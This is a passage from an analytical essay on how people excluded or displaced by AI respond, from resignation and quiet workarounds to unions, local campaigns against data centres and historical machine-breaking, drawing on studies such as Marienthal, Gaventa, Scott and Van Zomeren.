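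The study has limits as a guide to exclusion. About sixty people had emigrated, most of them under forty, so the village may have lost the people most likely to organise. The villagers also became poor and unemployed at the same time. The unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, the resigned families 30, and the most neglected 19. Marienthal is therefore weak evidence about people who lose their work but keep a decent income. Lazarsfeld expected resignation to give way to mental and physical collapse, not revolt, as clothes and savings ran out.

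### Unemployment and voting

More than 90 percent of Marienthal's voters still went to the polls, but Austrian law required them to. Where voting is optional, people who have lost a job tend to vote less. The University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study* summarises research by Leo Azzollini, who found that Europeans who had been unemployed, even if they had since found work, were 9 percent less likely to vote than those who had never been unemployed.

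The gap was 13 percent in areas where unemployment was low and about 6 percent where it was high. Azzollini attributes this to stigma, which is worse for someone whose neighbours all have jobs. If so, white-collar workers who lose their jobs to AI one at a time in prosperous cities may be more likely to withdraw from politics than people in a town that loses its factory. But the research compared different people rather than following the same people before and after they lost a job, and some of those who lost jobs may have rarely voted even before.

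People who stop voting may still take part in politics in other ways. *Personal crises reduce voter turnout* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an American study that linked job loss, eviction and money trouble to lower turnout. The study also found that such crises pushed some people into other kinds of political action, more often when the crisis was already a political issue, as the pandemic was.

### How defeat lowers what people ask for

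Unlike Marienthal's workers, the coal miners of the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, still had an employer to confront, but most of them kept quiet. A British company had owned much of the valley since the late nineteenth century and took its wealth out as coal and rent, while residents were poor and often sick or injured from mining. John Gaventa studied why they put up with this in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980).

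Gaventa borrowed a theory of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that the powerful can win open disputes, keep issues from coming up at all, and influence what other people want or think possible. In *Beyond the Prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) explains that the company and its local allies did all three in the valley, and that each made the next easier.

Suppose a mining family thinks the company pays too little tax on its land, which leaves the school short of money. The family complains to the county and loses. Next time they say nothing, because they expect to lose again and know that the company owns their house, so no official has to refuse them. Since nobody raises the matter, no candidate campaigns on it. The family's children grow up without hearing that the county could tax the company more, and come to think of an underfunded school as a fact of life in the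 mountains. By then nobody in the valley has much practice at organising, so anyone who tries again will probably fail, which strengthens the belief that trying is pointless.

The valley's miners had fought hard for a union in the early 1930s, but mine owners and local officials crushed the attempt. Decades later, many supported the corrupt leadership of their own union against the reformer Jock Yablonski, whom gunmen murdered in 1969 on the union president's orders. Such loyalty also occurs outside mining towns. Krakovsky (2015) describes research by the sociologist Robb Willer and others suggesting that people who feel powerless can become more supportive of a system that disadvantages them, while those who feel powerful are more likely to criticise it.

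It is hard to prove that people would want something they never ask for. Gaventa's best evidence was that the miners had made demands in the past, when they thought they had a chance. Later events also support him. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) describes two organisations that began as small groups in communities controlled by the mining companies and spread across Tennessee and Kentucky, campaigning against destructive mining and unfair taxes. Both grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. People had apparently cared about these issues all along, and learning who was responsible helped.

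The plumber could go through the same stages with her bank. After three refusals she stops applying, and the bank records fewer complaints. An apprentice who has never seen anyone question a credit score does not realize it is possible.

### What changed in the theory of learned helplessness

Psychologists seemed to have found a laboratory version of this process in 1967. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave two groups of dogs identical electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group had a partner in the first, and its shocks stopped only when its partner pressed the panel. The researchers then put all the dogs in a box where they could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to escape, but the others mostly failed. Seligman and Maier concluded that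 the second group had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and called this learned helplessness.

More than fifty years later, Seligman and Maier think they had the theory backwards. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) argue in *From helplessness to controllability* that long exposure to something unpleasant causes passivity by itself, unless animals learn that they have control. In rats, such exposure strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the animals more fearful and less likely to escape. When a rat discovers that it can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex dampens this response, and the discovery also protects it from the effects of later shocks it cannot stop. However, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) still write in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* that repeatedly perceiving a lack of control may lead to learned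 helplessness.

If the revised theory applies to people, a long period of hardship under an AI system might be enough to make them passive, even without repeated defeats, unless they had some experience of changing what happened to them. Winning an early appeal might then do more to keep a benefit claimant from becoming passive than repeated assurances that appeals are possible.

However, the animal experiments are weak evidence about voters. In the original experiments the passivity wore off within two or three days, while people in the valley stayed quiet for decades. Unlike the dogs, the miners also had sensible reasons for silence, since a man who complained could lose his job and his house in the same week.

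### Why opponents of AI may fail to unite

Many people who might oppose AI are neither poor nor used to losing. They may do nothing simply because AI has not affected them yet. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a mathematical model to explain why the first people to lose their work then get no support from the others.

In the model, one movement wants to stop AI from replacing people and another wants to deploy it freely. Each is split into parts along a line, and they fight a series of battles at the front between them. The winner of each battle moves the front forward by one part, and a movement loses when the front has passed through all its parts. A movement that divides its resources among more parts has less to use in each battle. If the AI side has *s* times its opponents' resources and *n* parts, and the opponents have *m* parts,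 the opponents win each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

If the AI side is strong enough, its opponents always do best by uniting completely. For example, suppose the AI side has five times the resources of its opponents, split among ten companies. If the opponents form a single bloc, they win two battles in three and have about a 50 percent chance of winning overall. If they split into two blocs, each battle is even and their overall chance falls to 17 percent. If they split into four, it falls below 0.1 percent.

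But uniting across professions costs money. Suppose illustrators who have lost commissions to AI ask an accountant for $500 towards their campaign, and her profession's support would raise the chance of winning from 17 to 50 percent. If she thinks winning would be worth $3,000 to her over the years, her expected gain is about $1,000, and she should pay. If she thinks AI will hardly affect accountants and values winning at $900, her expected gain is only about $300, and she declines.

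Park and Tegmark call this second accountant naive and list four other kinds of people who will wait and see. Myopic people care too little about the future. Collaborationists expect to benefit if AI wins. Defeatists think the AI side is too strong for their help to make a difference. Complacent people think their help isn't needed because the AI side is so weak. Because the model lets any member veto a merger, one reluctant group can keep the movement divided.

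Park and Tegmark's main example is artists. In mid-2022, AI images were promising but flawed, and many artists decided the threat was exaggerated. A year later, the images were good enough to take away many artists' income. Park and Tegmark also quote leaders of AI companies who played down future harms or called AI's victory inevitable, though they concede that such quotations do not prove an intent to divide opponents.

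Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. An accountant who expects AI to bring her more clients may be right, in which case she and the illustrators have no common interest. The veto also makes each member's contribution decisive, whereas in reality she can keep her $500 and hope that other accountants pay. Uniting is therefore probably even harder than the model implies.

The opposition that has appeared since 2023 is divided, as the model would predict. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) lists lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres that would use public drinking water, and tens of thousands of letters to British members of parliament about private data. These campaigns have different grievances and mostly different members. But they show that people will act without fearing for their own jobs or feeling solidarity with illustrators, for example to oppose a data centre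 near their homes.

Some of the first people affected have also won concessions without a united movement. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and secured contractual limits on AI use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, although the settlement did not stop it from selling models that compete with writers.

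The model fits less well with the reasons people hold back. Park and Tegmark want future victims to realise how serious the threat is. But in the British and American experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people became less willing to engage politically with AI after reading that it would replace workers. A warning can convince the accountant both that she has a lot to lose and that she cannot win, and in the model the second belief can cancel out the effect of the first. Defeatism may now be the bigger obstacle. In a survey for the institute that Devlin leads, 70 percent of respondents thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. People who think this need evidence that opposition works more than they need another warning.

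### Resistance that nobody announces

According to Gaventa, the American political scientist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that by asking why the valley was quiet, Gaventa may have overlooked resistance that its people hid from researchers as well as from the company. Scott thought that no system of power, however overwhelming, could secure complete consent.

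He had reached this view in a Malaysian rice-growing village, where he lived for more than a year at the end of the 1970s to research *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Combine harvesters had recently arrived. They saved the richer farmers money and deprived poor families of the harvest wages they relied on. The poor did not riot, and to a visitor they would have seemed polite and resigned.

In private, they called the rich greedy and accused them of abandoning their duties to their neighbours. At work, they deliberately worked slowly, pretended not to understand, and took small amounts of rice. Groups of women who transplanted seedlings by hand tried to avoid working for farmers who had hired the machines. They never declared a boycott and said only that they were busy or reluctant, so they could back down without admitting defiance. They did so when the farmers threatened to bring in outside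 workers.

Scott concluded that the poor obeyed because open defiance was dangerous, and that they had never accepted the arrangement as fair. Critics have objected that he counted too much as resistance, since a man who takes a sack of rice may be protesting or may just be hungry. Scott answered that the two motives go together, because the dispute was about who should have the rice. That is reasonable, but it means an outsider cannot tell how much of this behaviour is political. An employer likewise cannot assume that workers who do not complain are content.

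### Getting around the algorithm

Much of what Scott saw has equivalents under algorithmic management. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control workers and how workers respond. Some workers organise or go to court, but many resist individually by ignoring the software's recommendations, learning what it rewards and adjusting their behaviour to match, or settling matters directly with customers where the software cannot track them.

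People with secure professional jobs also resist quietly. Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) found that many judges and prosecutors in American criminal courts paid little attention to the risk scores that were supposed to guide decisions about defendants. They rarely had to justify this, because their status allowed them to rely on their own judgement.

Workers who depend on a platform have less room to withdraw or resist. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman studied freelancers on a website that kept its rating formula secret so that they could not manipulate their scores. Some experimented to find out what raised their scores. Others limited what they did on the site for fear of a drop they could not explain. The secrecy therefore discouraged honest workers from taking on new clients, as well as stopping people from cheating.

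Evasion can even make people more willing to stay in a job. Lindsey Cameron spent years studying ride-hailing drivers for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). Some followed the app's prompts closely, while others bent its rules to get better trips or avoid unpleasant passengers. Both groups felt that they were using skill and making their own choices, which helped keep them working on terms they had no part in setting. Drivers who get better trips by bending the rules also earn a little more, which gives them less reason to complain about the rate per mile.

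### Refusing AI, or hiding its use

Office workers can also decline to use the AI tools their employers buy. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31 percent of American employees admitted to refusing to use AI tools or their output. Writer called this sabotaging the company's AI strategy, which is a strong term for not using a program. Some of these employees may fear for their jobs, and others may have tried the tool and found that it made their work worse. Managers can't distinguish between these reasons from low usage alone.

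Many more people use AI and hide it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 57 percent of the employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it and presented its output as their own. An employee who finishes a report in one hour instead of four has a reason to keep quiet, because the employer might respond by assigning more reports or cutting staff. Hiding AI use is as much a way to keep a benefit as it is resistance, but like resistance, it leaves managers knowing less about how the work gets done.

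Consumers can also refuse to use AI, but this only partly limits their exposure to it. Devlin suggests not generating pointless images and ignoring AI summaries, but one person in her institute's survey distinguished between giving up AI and no longer being exposed to it. The plumber, for example, can delete the chatbot from her phone, but her bank will still use AI to score her application.

Quiet resistance gives people an extra break, a better fare, a free afternoon or, for a judge, a decision she made herself. These gains matter to people who have few others. But they go unrecorded, so no one can bargain over them or pass them on to the next worker as a right. Quiet resistance also doesn't change the bank's lending rules, the app's pay formula or the choice to use an algorithm at all.

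The secrecy that protects these workers also prevents their employers from learning what is wrong. If drivers openly reject a bad instruction, the company may have to fix it, but if they pretend to follow it, the instruction appears to work in the company's records. A platform that notices a workaround can also block it for every driver overnight, whereas the farmers in Scott's village had to watch their labourers one field at a time.

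## Organised opposition through local government, unions and elections

A company can quickly block one driver's workaround, but it has more trouble when a thousand drivers log off on the same evening. Most people who share a grievance never organise like this. They need reasons to act together, and it helps if somebody nearby has the power to grant what they want.

### What makes people act together

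*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined results from 182 separate samples to test three predictors of whether people act collectively on behalf of a disadvantaged group, for example by signing a petition or joining a demonstration. Perceived injustice is the judgement or feeling that others treat one's group unfairly. Group efficacy is the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. Social identity is how strongly people feel they belong to the group.

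Injustice, efficacy and identity predicted collective action about equally well, with average correlations of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.38. Each accounted for 12 to 14 percent of the differences between people. But most of the studies measured only what people supported or intended to do. When researchers measured what people had actually done, the correlations fell to 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30.

Group efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve something by acting together, helps to explain how people who feel powerless can still resist. Seeman's powerlessness concerns what a person can achieve alone, so the plumber may be sure that another letter from her would change nothing and still believe that the bank would give in to 5,000 angry customers.

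Anger also predicted action better (0.49) than judging something unfair did (0.34). Identifying with a movement predicted action better (0.43) than identifying with the disadvantaged group did (0.34). The plumber is therefore more likely to act if she sees herself as a campaigner for fair lending than if she sees herself only as self-employed.

Van Zomeren and colleagues used the 27 samples that measured all three predictors to estimate how they work together. Identity had a direct effect on collective action of 0.21. It also strengthened people's sense of injustice (by 0.26) and of efficacy (by 0.19), each of which had an effect of 0.28 on action. These two indirect routes add up to 0.13, more than a third of identity's total effect of 0.34. The calculation assumes that identity comes first, but people may also come to identify with a group because they marched with it.

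Injustice predicted action against a particular new threat, such as a plant next door (0.41), better than action against a long-standing disadvantage, such as discrimination (0.28). The difference for efficacy was similar but less certain, while identity predicted action equally well in both cases. This suggests that people would organise more readily against a data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI systems, than against the gradual spread of automated decisions.

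Sociologists who study resource mobilisation doubt that grievances explain much about protest. They point out that nearly every society has much more injustice than protest, and they argue that protest depends on organisations that can supply money, staff and lawyers. Other researchers emphasise political opportunity, or how open the authorities are to pressure. In 1973 the political scientist Peter Eisinger compared 43 American cities and found that protest was most common where city government was partly open. It was less common in very open cities, where people had easier ways to get results, and in closed ones, where they had little hope of getting any.

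Marienthal's workers had a grievance, a strong shared identity and a party to organise them. But the owners had already closed the factory, and no council had the power to reopen it.

### When every bank uses the same software

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that dissatisfied customers, employees and citizens have two main options, to leave (exit) or to stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty makes them more willing to try voice first. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. When the parents who would have complained loudest move their children to a private school, the public school loses the people most likely to improve it.

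Leaving an organisation helps much less when the alternatives use similar AI systems. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only one such applicant in 125. If they buy their scores from the same supplier, all three will refuse the same one in five. The plumber can still close her account, but the other banks will give her the same score. A claimant refused a state benefit could only leave by moving abroad.

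When people can't avoid an AI system by going elsewhere, more of them have a reason to protest, and when many institutions use the same supplier, those people have a common opponent. In 2023 an American named Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley said that more than 100 employers had rejected him and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Mobley could connect the rejections because he had applied through Workday's platform each time. Borrowers, however, rarely see the name of the company that scored them, so they may never find out that others have the same complaint.

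### Unions that won terms on AI

A union can turn employees' separate complaints into one demand. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days and produced unusually precise rules on AI. Under the contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use it to justify reducing a writer's pay or credit. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

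The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI systems on writers' scripts. It expired in May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over AI again when much more capable systems were on the market.

In 2018 the Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, won advance notice of new technology that would affect jobs, along with training for workers whose jobs changed. It renewed these protections in November 2023, when three large casino companies agreed to five-year contracts shortly before a strike deadline. The new contracts added severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology, including AI, eliminates a worker's job.

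The two unions reduced different kinds of exclusion. Writers gained some control over whether they have to work with AI. Casino workers gained time and money, but the company can still replace bartenders with machines. Both unions could bargain because their old contracts were ending and the employers needed new ones. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the bank's rejected loan applicants have no collective contract to negotiate.

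### Decisions within reach

A developer usually needs a permit or a zoning change to build a data centre, so residents who oppose it also have a date to prepare for. A local board discusses the request at a public meeting announced in advance. Its members live nearby, and a few hundred votes may decide whether they keep their seats. If people organise mainly where they can still affect a decision, data centres should attract far more organised opposition than the AI systems inside them.

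Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025) describes small opposition groups that usually form around a single project, write letters and speak at government meetings. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters removed two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every town council member who had supported an Amazon project.

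Some places have adopted moratoriums before any developer arrived. According to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbours, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts until 2031. This makes sense if people act where they have influence, since a town is freest to write rules before a company has spent money on land and lawyers.

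These examples show that people try to influence local decisions when they can, but not that they would have stayed quiet otherwise. A better test would compare similar places whose local governments have different powers. For example, county boards in Virginia can zone land, while counties in Texas generally cannot. If having a local decision to influence leads people to organise, rural Texans should organise less than Virginians who face similar projects. Virginia had 42 of the 142 groups in the 2025 report, but it also has far more data centres, so the raw count is not a fair comparison.

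### What "blocked or delayed" means

Most figures on the movement's size come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. The project describes its work as nonpartisan and sells its detailed reports. Its researchers collect cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

The number of recorded groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the same three months, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. In the second quarter, opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, and the number of groups rose by only ten, to 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing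 resistance* (2026). Those 45 projects still amounted to more than half of the large developments that the researchers began tracking that quarter.

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if it has missed its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. A block is often not final. In May 2024 Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona after residents objected, and three months later it announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so the first one still counts as blocked. It accounts for more than three-quarters of the $18 billion of blocked projects in the 2025 report. The report also lists a Virginia project as delayed although the county had approved it five months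 earlier.

Developers can therefore leave too. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may just move the project to the next town, where residents have to start organising from nothing.

Data Center Watch acknowledges that projects also run late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected about a third of the data centres due to open in 2026 to open late or never, citing power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline's database listed only nine cancelled projects in February 2026. The larger totals are a better measure of how often developers meet organised opposition than of how much computing capacity opponents have prevented.

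People also repeat the totals carelessly. In September 2026 the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) attributed $64 billion of blocked and delayed projects to local restrictions in 2026, but the figure comes from the report covering the period up to March 2025.

### From town boards to state governments

In 2026 the dispute reached state legislatures. Lawmakers in 15 states introduced bills to pause data center approvals, according to the North Dakota Legislature. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

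On 4 June, New York's legislature voted to stop issuing certain permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts for a year. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order, the first statewide moratorium in the country. It pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for sites of 50 megawatts or more and exempts applications that officials had already declared complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The state will use the year to write rules on bills, the environment and payments to local communities.

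Other states have imposed conditions instead of a general pause on building. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that Texas, which has a Republican governor, stopped connecting new data centres to its electricity grid until it had completed an audit, and that Pennsylvania enacted what its Democratic governor called the strictest guardrails in the nation.

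### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, American voters took the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that favoured them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain large developments.

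All three moratoriums and one of the partial bans were in Maine. After the governor's veto, opponents there could still turn to town ballots.

The question is less settled than the result suggests, because nine of the 40 votes were non-binding and measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Still, the consistency across ten states is hard to dismiss, and voters had also chosen limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

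It is much less clear whether AI decided any contests between candidates. Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats on the same day, but voters had many other reasons to vote against the party in power. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently wins or loses elections, though candidates in both parties were talking about data centres more.

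In national campaigns, much of the money came from the AI industry, so voters who wanted AI companies to have less influence over politics could find them funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation.

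With a ballot measure, that voter can reject a data centre without accepting a candidate's views on abortion or taxes, or trusting the candidate to keep a promise.

### Power bills or AI

People may be using these votes as a local way to oppose AI and the companies that own it, or they may not want a large, noisy building that might raise their electricity bills, whatever its computers do.

The reasons opponents give mostly support the second explanation. The 2025 report from Data Center Watch lists utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. When Hochul announced New York's moratorium, she said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, depleted water or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the November results to electricity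 costs and local control as well as the speed of AI construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links them to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers.

A planned data centre also provoked a revolt among Dutch voters before most people had heard of generative AI. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam, approved a plan by Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build the largest data centre in the Netherlands on farmland. Opponents objected to the loss of land and to a foreign technology company using scarce renewable electricity. In the local elections of March 2022, a party that opposed the plan came first. Meta suspended the project that month and abandoned it in July, four months before ChatGPT's release. The voters did not stop Meta on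 their own, because the national government, which owned part of the land, had also become reluctant.

However, the reasons people give a planning board are a poor guide to their motives. The board can refuse a data centre because of its noise or water use, but it generally has no authority to refuse one because the software inside will replace clerks. Opponents who want to win will therefore talk about noise, and a translator who has lost her work to AI may make the same complaint as a neighbour who only wants to sleep.

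Opinion polls should help to separate these motives, because respondents don't have to persuade a planning board, but the headline figures combine people who fear for their jobs with people who fear for their water, without showing how many there are of each. A survey cited in the 2025 report found that most Americans supported data centres in general but were sceptical of having one in their own community, as is usual with unpopular buildings. By 2026 opposition had hardened. McGuireWoods cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Rogelberg describes a Heatmap Pro poll in which seven in ten opposed one near their home.

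Some details suggest that people oppose data centres partly because of AI itself. In the Heatmap poll, opposition was strongest among Democrats and young people. Young people are less likely to own a home that might lose value and have more of their working lives ahead of them, although they may also care more about the climate. More than 500,000 people signed an online petition against a single project in Tennessee, and many of them probably live too far away to be affected by its noise. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that both the right and the left now have arguments against AI as well as against data centres.

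To separate the motives, researchers could describe the same building, with the same noise and power use, to randomly chosen groups as an AI data centre, a centre for storing hospital records or a factory. They could also tell some participants that the developer would cover any rise in their bills. Until someone does this, the most plausible reading is that ordinary objections start most of the local disputes, while distrust of AI companies helps the disputes spread and makes the usual offers of jobs and tax revenue less persuasive.

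Residents also complain about who makes the decision. Some developers have required local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents learned about a project only after negotiations had begun. Bonatesta reports that in November, voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves the right to approve or reject any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water daily. The measure gives residents the kind of input that Scharpf thought could make people accept a decision. It does not ban large developments, and residents may still approve them.

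Campaigners who oppose AI itself face a harder task. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) profiles Laiba Rehman, a British student who suspended her astrophysics degree because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI, which wants companies to stop developing artificial general intelligence until governments can regulate it effectively. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest for government action. A few opponents of AI have turned to threats and attacks, but most of the campaigners in the article use democratic methods like hers.

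No planning board can grant what Rehman wants, and she has no hearing to prepare for. Even if the British government agreed with her, it could not stop companies in California or China. The residents of Grove City can vote on whether to allow a data centre in their town, but if they refuse, the software that scores their loan applications can run just as well in another state.

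## Sabotage and violence

Hardly any people turn to force, even when they have no planning board to petition and no ballot measure to vote on. Research on protest and rebellion offers some clues about the few who do, but most of it concerns students, religious minorities and ethnic groups, so it applies only indirectly to people shut out by technology.

### Contempt and loss of faith in protest

Van Zomeren and colleagues found that people are more likely to take collective action when they believe their group can achieve its goals (group efficacy), but the evidence comes mostly from studies of ordinary protest. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) suspected that people consider violence when they think their group cannot win by ordinary means.

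They also distinguished anger from contempt. Angry people usually want the other side to behave better, so they have a reason to stay within the rules. People who feel contempt have given up on the other side and have less reason to care what it thinks of them.

In a January 2008 survey, 332 students in the German state of Hesse, which had introduced tuition fees, rated how likely they were to take part in actions ranging from demonstrations to attacks on the police. All of these actions had already happened during the protests over the fees. Students' willingness to protest lawfully was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of belief in the students' power, on a seven-point scale, and 0.38 points higher for each extra point of anger.

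Angrier students were more willing to block buildings and motorways, as they were to join ordinary protests, but they were no more willing to use violence. Willingness to use violence was slightly higher among students with more contempt for supporters of the fees, and slightly lower among those who believed more strongly in the students' power. These links depend on a handful of answers, because so few students would consider violence at all.

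Two further surveys partly supported these findings. Among 156 Muslim students in India, contempt was again associated with sympathy for violence, but the link between low efficacy and sympathy for violence was too weak to rule out chance. The other survey, of 466 British Muslims, asked about British foreign policy and used a measure close to external political efficacy, with statements about whether votes matter and whether the government does the right thing. People who scored low on this measure were more sympathetic to violence against Western soldiers in Muslim countries, but not to violence against civilians. People who felt more contempt were more sympathetic to both kinds of violence.

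The result for contempt is therefore more reliable than the result for efficacy. All three surveys asked people about their attitudes or intentions only once, so people who already favoured violence may have dismissed peaceful protest to justify themselves. Morgana Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues found in 2021 that people who justified radical action after a court ruling thought their group was more effective, not less.

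A 1990 experiment tested exclusion more directly. Stephen Wright and colleagues told participants that they had failed to get into a better-off group. Participants chose to break the rules together mainly when the group was completely closed to people like them. When it admitted even a tiny quota of them, they tended to act alone. An appeals system that occasionally lets somebody win might also discourage collective resistance, whether or not it is fair.

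Contempt tends to develop from anger that gets no response, especially towards people one cannot influence. An example is the anger of someone who has sent a benefits office the same explanation four times and received the same letter each time. But feeling powerless is far too common to identify the few people who might become violent. Most American adults in Pew's survey felt they had little control over AI, and almost all people who feel this way live with it peacefully.

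### Ethnic groups without a share of power

In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) studied actual rebellions. With the help of country experts, they recorded whether each politically relevant ethnic group in the world had a share of central government power in each year from 1946 to 2005, for a total of 29,519 group-years. They identified the years in which a rebellion began in a group's name, counting only conflicts with the government that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year.

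Rebellions began in 0.66 percent of the years in which a group was excluded from power and in 0.23 percent of the years in which it was included. These figures exaggerate the gap a little, because some included groups controlled the whole government and had nobody to rebel against. Cederman and colleagues left those groups out of their main model, controlled for national income, population, the group's size and its past conflicts, and still found that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel.

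Losing power seemed to raise the risk of rebellion even more than lacking it did. Groups whose position had worsened in the previous two years were about five times as likely to rebel as included groups. Groups that had no share of central power but ran their own region rebelled in only 0.24 percent of years, about as often as groups in government. Regional power may therefore partly make up for exclusion from central power, though the estimate for these groups was less certain after adding the controls.

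The finding about recent loss probably applies best to people with no say over AI systems, because it fits what Kurer found among routine workers who feared decline. Most of the other findings apply poorly. An ethnic group usually has leaders, a homeland and a shared identity, while people rejected by the same software seldom know of one another. The risk of rebellion was also much higher in poor countries than in the rich ones where AI is spreading fastest. Even excluded groups started only one rebellion for every 150 years of exclusion.

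### The Luddites

The English textile workers known as Luddites had almost no lawful way to influence their trade. Most could not vote, and growing towns such as Manchester and Leeds had no Members of Parliament of their own. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made unions illegal. Workers could still petition Parliament, and did repeatedly.

In Yorkshire, croppers, the skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, asked Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted machinery in their trade. Parliament repealed those laws instead, in 1809. In Lancashire, handloom weavers asked for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons turned them down in 1808.

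The machine breaking began in March 1811 among the stocking makers of Nottinghamshire. They objected to employers who cut their pay, hired untrained workers and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart, not to the knitting frames themselves, which they had worked with for generations. Bands of men smashed these employers' frames at night, often sparing the frames of employers who paid the customary rate. They signed their threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot".

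In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire and became deadlier. In April, defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally wounded two attackers, and later that month gunmen murdered William Horsfall, the owner of another mill. Parliament had already made frame breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Attacks resumed in the Midlands and largely ended in 1816, after a raid on a Loughborough lace factory for which several more men were hanged.

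The stocking makers kept using lawful methods after the violence started. In 1812 their committee asked Parliament for a bill to regulate the trade, which the House of Lords rejected that July. Some workers collected signatures while others broke frames, and the same men may have done both.

The Luddites began breaking machines around 1811, when war had closed export markets, bread had become expensive and employers had cut wages. These hardships explain the timing better than the workers' lack of say does, because they had never had the vote and unions had already been illegal for more than a decade. Their exclusion does help to explain why their anger took the form of machine-breaking.

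### Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots?

In 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, which separated grain from the husk. Labourers had threshed by hand through the winter, when there was little other work, and could earn half their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

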